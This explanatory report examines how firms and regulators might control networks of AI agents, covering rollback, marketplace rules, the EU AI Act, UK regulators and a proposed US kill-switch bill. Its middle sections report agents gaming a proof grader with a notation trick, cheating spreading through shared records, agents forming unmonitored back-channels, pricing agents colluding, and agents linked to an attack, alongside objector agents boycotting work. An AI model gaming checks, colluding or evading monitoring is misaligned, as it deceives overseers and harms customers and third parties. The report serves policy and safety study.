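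Passing a few drills is only modest evidence that a stop order works. Ten successful drills in a row would not rule out a failure rate of about a quarter at the usual 95% confidence level. A joint drill by the supermarket, the bottler and the marketplace would also leave out the haulier's agent, because none of them knows it exists. Reid and colleagues recommend joint tests of this sort, but facilities for testing agents from many independent organisations together are still at the research stage.

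### What firms can undo

Rollback means restoring a system to its state before an agent's action. Banks and social media companies already use some of the tools for this when they cancel fraudulent payments and take down posts. Chan and colleagues also mention experimental software that runs an agent's actions and can return to a saved state. Rollback across several firms' systems is mostly a proposal.

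By 10:30, the bottler has spent $3,000 printing labels for the order, and the haulier's agent has sent the supermarket's delivery plan to the rental company.

| What happened | What the firms can do |
|---|---|
| The supermarket's agent raised the sales forecast in its database | Correct the entry |
| The supermarket paid the bottler $40,000 | Cancel the payment if it is still pending; otherwise the bottler has to refund it |
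| The haulier hired ten trucks for $4,000 | Cancel, with the rental company keeping a $1,000 fee |
| The bottler printed $3,000 of labels | Compensate the bottler |
| The rental company received the delivery plan | Change the plan, since nobody can be sure of recalling it |

Even the database entry can be hard to reverse. If the supermarket restores its whole database to 9:00, it also erases every genuine order since then. It is better to add a new entry that cancels the false one, as accountants do. The supermarket then has to find anything that other agents calculated from the false entry.

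Easy reversal also has drawbacks. Chan and colleagues warn that people may supervise their agents less carefully if somebody else will undo the mistakes, and that sellers find it harder to plan when buyers can cancel unpredictably. They suggest that firms could pay for access to rollback through insurance, with the user bearing part of each loss.

### Who has to agree to a rollback

The supermarket might persuade its bank to reverse only the $40,000 payment. The bottler would lose the $3,000 it spent on labels and the $6,000 it paid the haulier, and ten trucks would still arrive to collect the unwanted water.

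A fairer rollback starts at the end of the chain. The rental company refunds $3,000 and keeps its fee. The haulier, which has lost $1,000, refunds $5,000 to the bottler. The bottler has now lost $1,000 on haulage and $3,000 on labels, so it refunds $36,000 to the supermarket. In general, the first buyer gets back

refund = price paid − all the losses further along the chain

and everyone else ends up where they started. The supermarket bears the whole $4,000, which seems reasonable because its agent began the chain, though it might have a claim against the weather service.

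This needs the agreement of the supermarket, the bottler and the haulier, but not the rental company, whose terms already allow the cancellation. Nobody wants to go first, because the bottler would lose money if it refunded the supermarket and the haulier then refused to pay. The firms could agree that all the refunds take effect together or not at all. The marketplace could enforce this between the supermarket and the bottler by holding their money, but it has no power over the haulier.

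If the haulier refuses or doesn't reply, the other two firms can still cancel their own deal, but they would share $9,000 of losses instead of $4,000. The haulier might prefer this, because it would keep $6,000 after spending $4,000 on trucks.

Firms can make such disputes rarer by agreeing beforehand when a rollback applies. Chan and colleagues suggest contracts under which a transaction is reversed if a neutral third party finds that one agent manipulated the other. The supermarket and the bottler could use a similar clause for orders based on false public data, but they would have to define it narrowly, or buyers would use it to escape purchases they regretted.

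A clearance period, which Reid and colleagues also recommend, gives people time to cancel before a deal becomes final. With a two-hour period, the supermarket could have cancelled at 10:30 at no cost, as long as the bottler's agent had waited for the order to clear before booking trucks. If every agent in the chain waits, the last order becomes final about six hours after the first. That delay would be serious in a real heatwave, so firms might want clearance periods only for unusually large orders.

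None of this requires the haulier to register its agent, and the bottler may have no way to make it do so. The bottler can still limit how much it could lose, as Reid and colleagues advise when a firm can't verify a counterparty. If it had agreed to pay on delivery, with a $1,000 cancellation fee, it could have cancelled the booking at 10:30 without knowing whether it was dealing with a person or an agent.

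## Who can set and enforce rules for agents that stay connected

The bottler in the last example could limit its own losses, but it had no way to make the haulier register its agent. Rules that cover many firms' agents need someone to write them and a way to enforce them. The agents could set and enforce rules among themselves, the owner of a marketplace or forum could do it for everyone who uses it, and governments could do it by law.

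### Agents that police one another

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which reports an experiment in which some agents tried to stop others from breaking a rule. Clark describes the experiment in detail in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472*. The researchers gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The problems ranged from simple ones to unproved conjectures, and an automatic grader checked each proof. The researchers instructed the agents not to cheat and warned that any agent caught bypassing the grader would get no credit.

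The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library. When the grader accepted a proof, the system put it in the library for everyone to read, and the problem left the pool. Agents could also send complaints to the organisers, but nobody read them during the run.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then found that the grader would accept a proof even if the agent had redefined the problem's notation to make the conjecture trivially true. Other agents saw the trick in the library, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted proofs for the remaining 34 problems. That is about one every 48 seconds, up from one every 92 seconds, although the remaining problems were presumably harder.

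Only 14 of the 100 agents cheated. Nine used the trick without much hesitation, and five held back at first and then joined in. Another 24 refused and objected, and 62 never noticed what was happening.

The objectors checked the false proofs, warned other agents and proposed repairs to the grader. One of them, prover-beta, wrote in its journal that it would stop proving theorems until somebody restored integrity. Another asked the organisers to take away the cheats' credit and reopen the problems. It also guessed that the exercise was a test of the agents' alignment, so its behaviour may not show what it would do elsewhere.

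None of this prevented the cheating. The agents could complain about a false proof, but they had no tool for removing it from the library or penalising its author. A boycott may even have helped the cheats, since it left them with fewer competitors. The objectors did leave the organisers a list of offenders and suggested repairs that would help with cleaning up afterwards.

The way the organisers gave credit also put pressure on honest agents. An agent could work on a real proof and lose credit for the problem to another agent that submitted a trick. Some of the five late joiners gave this as their reason for joining. Others saw false proofs pass the grader and concluded that the warning in their instructions was a bluff.

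### What one run can show

The experiment shows that this sequence of events can happen, but not how often. It was run only once, so even though the events occurred, their true frequency could be as low as 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The 100 agents don't count as 100 independent observations, because they ran on the same model and read one another's work.

Controlled experiments are more informative about why the objections failed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with a design fixed in advance. Agents received programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

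Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. In teams, where a shared record showed what others had submitted, 94% cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted. A warning from an honest agent helped a great deal if it came early enough. After reading the same warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed the cheat without a label, compared with 82% when the record labelled it as accepted.

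DeepMind's library held only proofs that the grader had accepted, so the objectors gave their warnings at the stage when, according to Vaid's evidence, warnings have the least effect. Where a warning appeared also mattered, because a message in the chat made a difference but an honest agent's note in the record itself made almost none.

Vaid also tested something close to a sanction. In one version, the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent responsible, which reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the agents that saw them afterwards still cheated. One explanation is that the record showed agents a method that worked, regardless of how it was labelled. If so, removing a rejected cheat from the record might be better than marking it as rejected, but Vaid did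 not test this.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. But the ranking of models may depend on the task, so choosing a better-behaved model may not be enough. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

### The case for channels that people can monitor

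DeepMind's researchers conclude that people should give agents legitimate channels for communicating and monitor them. The Indian Express quotes their argument that depriving agents of such channels "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels". If agents will communicate anyway, it is better for them to do so where people can read the messages and other agents can object.

The experiment doesn't test this, since it had no comparison group without legitimate channels. OpenAI's agents built message boards when nobody had given them one, and Anthropic's pricing agents turned to a public listings board after losing their private channel. Those cases support the first half of the argument. There is much less evidence for the second half, that an official channel makes hidden ones less likely, and in DeepMind's run the cheat spread through the official library.

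A monitored channel also needs someone to read it quickly. Assuming the cheats worked at a steady pace, the organisers could have saved about 21 of the 34 problems by freezing the library ten minutes after the trick appeared. OpenAI aims to alert its safety teams within 30 minutes, but an alert at that limit would have come three minutes too late to save any.

The researchers also recommend graduated sanctions and collective-choice rules, both familiar from Elinor Ostrom's research on communities that share fisheries and pastures. Under graduated sanctions, penalties start small, which limits the damage from a false accusation, and grow with repeated offences. An agent that submits a false proof might lose credit for it the first time, lose access to the library the second time, and be removed from the experiment the third time. Collective-choice rules give those who have to follow the rules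 a say in changing them.

The outcome would depend heavily on the voting rule. If expelling an agent required a majority of all 100 agents, the 24 objectors would have lost, because 62 agents didn't know there was anything to vote on. If only votes cast counted, the objectors would have beaten the 14 cheats, as long as each agent had one vote and nobody could create more agents.

Agents can police one another across countries and companies, as long as they read the same channel. But DeepMind's agents shared a model and instructions that forbade cheating. When agents have different operators, one operator may have told its agents to ignore complaints from the others' agents. Only whoever runs the channel can exclude an agent from it.

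### Rules for a marketplace

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues forecast a large and permeable agent economy and suggest that its designers use auctions to allocate scarce resources such as computing power. Each user's agent would get the same number of credits to bid with. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people starting with equal purchasing power and bidding for what they wanted.

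For example, if a marketplace has 100 fast delivery slots a day for 200 users, an ordinary auction would give the slots to the users who could pay most. If users instead bid with credits and each gets the same number, a user who needs medicine tomorrow can spend heavily on one slot and do without others later. The credit auction makes access fairer, but it doesn't stop a winner from using a slot to deliver stolen goods, so the marketplace also needs other rules.

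A reputation record would show how an agent had behaved in earlier dealings. Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping this record in digitally signed credentials that an agent could carry from one market to another. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a later paper that Tomašev co-wrote, starts from the possibility that very general abilities will appear in a network of specialised agents before any single system has them. It therefore proposes measures for the market in which such agents would trade, including conditions for entry, limits on what each agent can access, and circuit breakers that halt activity when it becomes abnormal.

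Both papers present designs but do not test them on a working market. Some of the rules would be much easier than others to introduce in a market that is already running.

Limits are the easiest rules to add to a running marketplace, because they can apply to the next transaction whatever happened before. Entry conditions don't affect existing members unless the marketplace makes those members reapply. Reputation records need a history. If the marketplace starts everyone at zero, honest traders' years of good conduct and fraudulent traders' past misconduct no longer count. If it uses old ratings, it has to trust records that nobody designed for this purpose.

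Equal credits might meet the most resistance, since the users who currently win most of the slots would lose some of them.

### Moltbook as a test

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a useful test because it grew before it had many rules. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it in late January 2026, and within days it had about 1.5 million registered agents, roughly 88 for each known owner.

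That ratio would defeat most of the rules above if they applied to each agent instead of each person. If every agent got equal credits, the average owner would have 88 times as many as somebody with one agent. A daily spending limit of $1,000 per agent would let the average owner spend $88,000. An agent with a bad reputation could return under a new name.

A deposit would make new names more expensive. If each agent has to put down $500 and the marketplace catches half of all frauds, an operator loses an average of $250 per attempt, so the deposit deters frauds worth less than that. But an honest operator with 1,000 agents would have to tie up $500,000. The marketplace could ask for one deposit per person, covering all of that person's agents, but then it has to know who the person is.

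Checking owners would take much less work than checking agents. At five minutes each, staff would need about 1,400 hours to check 17,000 owners, compared with 125,000 hours for 1.5 million agents.

Moltbook's early records were also unreliable. In February, the security company Wiz reported a flaw in the site's database that exposed private messages and let outsiders change posts. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours, but a reputation system based on posts from before the fix would have relied on any that had been altered.

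Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, and the terms that followed reportedly made users solely responsible for what their agents did. So an owner can change the rules for existing members without asking each of them. The change gave Moltbook grounds to act against a user, though it still had to identify them. It is weaker evidence that an owner could impose burdensome rules, because most people lose little by leaving an agent social network.

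An owner might have more power in a market that firms depend on. In the earlier example, leaving a network of 1,000 firms costs a firm 90, so nearly every firm would accept a safety rule that cost it 50 rather than leave. Reliance makes separation more expensive, but it can make rules introduced late easier to enforce if one company owns the market. Reliance also lets the owner impose rules that serve only itself. Meta, for instance, offers its own personal agent, Muse, and a company in that position could write rules that favour its own agents over its rivals'.

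An owner may also do too little. If a marketplace takes a 2% commission on $10 million of monthly sales, banning agents that bring in a tenth of those sales costs it $20,000 a month. If those agents mainly harm people outside the marketplace, the owner gains little by banning them.

A marketplace's rules apply to anyone who trades there, including foreign and anonymous operators. They don't apply to the haulier's agent in the earlier incident, which hired trucks through an ordinary website, or to agents that meet on an abandoned wiki. If firms connect their agents directly through an open protocol, there may be no marketplace owner to set rules.

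### The EU AI Act

Governments can make rules for firms that never joined a marketplace. The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent attempt, but it predates the wide use of agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how well the Act fits agents.

The Act assigns duties by role. A model provider develops a general-purpose model, a system provider builds an application on it, and a deployer uses the application. In the water example, these might be an AI company, a firm that sells purchasing agents, and the supermarket. Most of the Act's duties for applications apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those for use in education or the administration of justice. An agent built only to order stock would probably not count as high-risk.

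Even for a high-risk system, the Act splits responsibility for oversight between the provider and the deployer. The provider must design the agent so that people can oversee and stop it, and must tell the deployer how to do so. The deployer must use competent staff, monitor the system and suspend it when certain risks arise, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act doesn't clearly require the deployer to put complex oversight measures into practice. Companies that make the tools an agent uses may fall outside the Act's main categories.

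The larger gap is between the roles. Gardhouse and colleagues write that governing interacting agents takes "ecosystem-level information that no single actor can obtain on its own". In the water example, the supermarket, the bottler and the haulier each hold part of the explanation. Providers must report a serious incident if they can establish a causal link to their system, but when several agents are involved, perhaps no provider can.

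Testing has the same weakness. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that safety in individual agents often doesn't carry over to groups. Vaid's experiments illustrate the problem for a regulator. A provider that tested the agent alone could truthfully report a 7% cheating rate, while a customer that put the same agent in a team could see 94%.

A code of practice under the Act goes a little further for the most capable models. It treats collusion with other AI systems as a possible source of risk, and lists ways to make groups of agents safer, such as identification methods and incident monitoring. But signing the code is voluntary, and signatories don't have to adopt those particular measures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the 24 companies that have signed, but Meta has not.

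Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, could start by pooling the information companies already have to provide. This would help only if a report named the other agents involved, so that the office could match it with reports about them. The office would also need staff to do the matching. It had about 125 in late 2025, and not all of them work on enforcement.

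### What the UK regulators expect

On 16 November 2026, the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum wrote jointly to ministers about personal AI agents. These regulators cover competition and consumer protection, financial services, data protection, and communications. According to Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), they expect firms to contact regulators early, meet legal requirements before launch, and reassess a product when they change it.

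The letter states expectations but creates no new duties. Its force comes from laws that the regulators already enforce. For example, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover for breaking consumer law. Black (2026) explains in *CMA Focus On Agentic AI And Impact On Consumers* that the law covers the conduct of AI agents in the same way as the conduct of people.

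Muse, which launched in the UK just over a week after the letter, is an early example of this. Meta changed its consumer terms after talks with the CMA, and agreed a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement with the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026), the ICO promises to supervise such products closely as they develop and to issue guidance in spring 2027.

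This was an easy case because it involved one company with one consumer product, regulators knew whom to contact, and Meta wanted British customers. Regulators can't learn from the arrangement what happens when Muse negotiates with another company's agent unless the monitoring covers both sides.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) thinks firms should set up governance before they deploy agents. But in a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England, described in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had already deployed them. These firms mostly used agents to support decisions that people made and carried out, so adding controls now may still be fairly easy. It would probably be harder once the agents were making the decisions themselves.

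### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives proposed a law to require a kill switch for emergencies. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to 23 July, days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The bill appears not to have become law by December 2026.

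Under the act described in Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, large developers would have to keep the ability to slow, restrict or shut down their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after certain incidents, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended AI behaviour causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Orders would have to be proportionate, so a developer might first block some accounts or disable one ability. The developer would carry out the order, and officials would check that it had.

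Switching off a model would stop agents that are already running on it, but it could also stop harmless agents that use the same model. If 10,000 firms run agents on one model and the agents of 20 firms are causing damage, blocking those 20 accounts is far better than switching off the model, provided that someone can identify them. The bill allows for moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version, which would reduce the harm from a wider shutdown.

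The bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. The company must also offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. As described, the bill might not cover the kind of case that prompted it, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models inside OpenAI, and an unreleased model has no outside users and earns nothing. The bill could still apply if it counted such a model together with the company's released models.

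In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that officials could use such a law immediately to solve a cyber intrusion. OpenAI's case supports him on timing, because the attack was over before the company knew that its own agents were responsible. Officials can't send an order to the right developer until someone knows whose agents are involved.

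Thierer also fears that companies would meet the government's minimum standard and stop there. They might, but the objection is weaker where companies currently do less than the minimum. The penalties might at least make them keep better inventories. The fine for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day. After its July shutdown, OpenAI took six days to find that one version of the model was still running. If an order had been in force for those six days, the maximum fine would have been $120 million.

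### Agents already in use and new agents

UK and EU rules treat existing agents differently. UK law applies equally to an agent that a firm launched last year and one that it launches tomorrow. The EU's duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 111 of the EU AI Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market before their start date, unless their design later changes significantly.

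The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and to avoid calling any later change significant. It also works poorly for agents, because an agent can gain access to a new database or start trading with new partners while its design stays the same. Those changes may affect the risk more than a new software version would.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Agents already in use | New agents or functions |
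|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Mostly exempt until the design changes significantly | Must comply if launched after the start date |
| UK consumer, data protection and financial law | In force | Covered now | Covered now; regulators expect an assessment before launch |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Would be covered if they use a covered company's model | Would be covered on the same terms |

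The UK regulators handle changing agents better because they expect a fresh assessment when a product changes. Legal 500 gives the example of an assistant that explains a household's spending and later starts to recommend loans. Its provider might then need authorisation as a credit broker. A retailer could similarly use a contract to require its supplier to get approval before an agent can issue refunds. The contract should also settle who can suspend a feature and what happens to transactions already under way.

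EU authorities can require a provider to withdraw or recall a system already on the market if it breaks the Act's rules. They can also ask other companies to restrict access to the interface users reach it through, which comes close to separation by government order.

### Dividing liability along a chain

Even if the law covers every firm in a chain, courts have to decide who pays. Suppose five firms' agents pass along a mistake that causes $100,000 of damage to somebody outside the chain. Any one of the firms could have prevented it by spending $30,000 on checks. If each firm has to pay a fifth of the damage, none will spend $30,000 on checks that would save it only $20,000.

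The law could instead let the victim claim the whole amount from any one of the firms. That firm could then try to recover shares from the others. A firm that expected the others to be bankrupt or impossible to trace would have good reason to pay for the checks, or to refuse to deal with agents whose operators it couldn't identify. The victim also wouldn't need to work out which agent made the decisive mistake. However, a large, solvent firm might have to pay for everybody else's errors and decide that connecting its agents isn't worth the risk.

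The firms can share risk by contract, but that contract can't take away an outsider's rights. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the UK regulators' report on AI and consumers finds that responsibility is harder to establish when several agents are involved. Some of the people the regulators consulted wanted logs that would let others trace each agent's actions.

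### Operators abroad and downloaded models

An operator might avoid strict rules by moving to another country. To address this, the EU Act covers providers anywhere in the world that sell into the EU, as well as systems whose output people use there. A foreign company with European customers has a reason to comply, since it could lose access to them. That threat does little to deter an operator that has no customers in Europe and only wants to steal from people there. Emotet's operators, for example, had no product for a regulator to withdraw.

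Models that anyone can download are even harder to govern. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't slow down or switch off the copies on other people's computers. Every running copy has an operator, but there may be thousands of them, and some will be impossible to find. The Kill Switch Act would miss nearly all of these operators, because it exempts personal and non-commercial use and covers only companies with large revenues.

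An agent running on a downloaded model still needs other people's services to do much damage. It may rent a server, pay through a bank or trade on a marketplace, and the companies providing these services can cut it off. Rules for these companies could therefore indirectly constrain an anonymous operator. They would work less well against agents that run on stolen computers and pay with stolen credentials.

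### How far existing law is enough

The best reply to these objections is that governments don't have to start from nothing, because firms are already responsible for what their agents do. Lewis Silkin quotes the UK regulators' view that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". Technology companies can't avoid this responsibility by describing themselves differently. In CNA's *AI agents could trigger financial regulation for tech firms, UK watchdog says*, the FCA warns that a company whose agent gives financial advice or provides payment services may need to follow financial regulation.

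A rule that already binds the deployer addresses much of the worry about acting too late, because it needs no transition period and applies however long the agents have been connected. It also gives the supermarket a reason to limit its agent's orders before anyone passes a law about agents.

But this approach depends on finding the deployer and showing that it broke a rule, and sometimes no firm has broken one. Anthropic's pricing agents, for example, could match prices just by reading public listings. Competition law generally prohibits firms from agreeing on or coordinating prices, but it usually allows a firm to observe its rivals' prices and respond. If every firm's agent did this independently, customers could pay as much as they would under a cartel, and regulators might have no firm to fine.

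Britain's market investigations are a partial answer. The Competition and Markets Authority can examine a whole market and order changes if competition isn't working well, even if no firm has broken the law. For example, it could require a marketplace to delay publishing prices so that agents couldn't respond to them immediately. But an investigation can take 18 months, and the pricing agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices in only three rounds.
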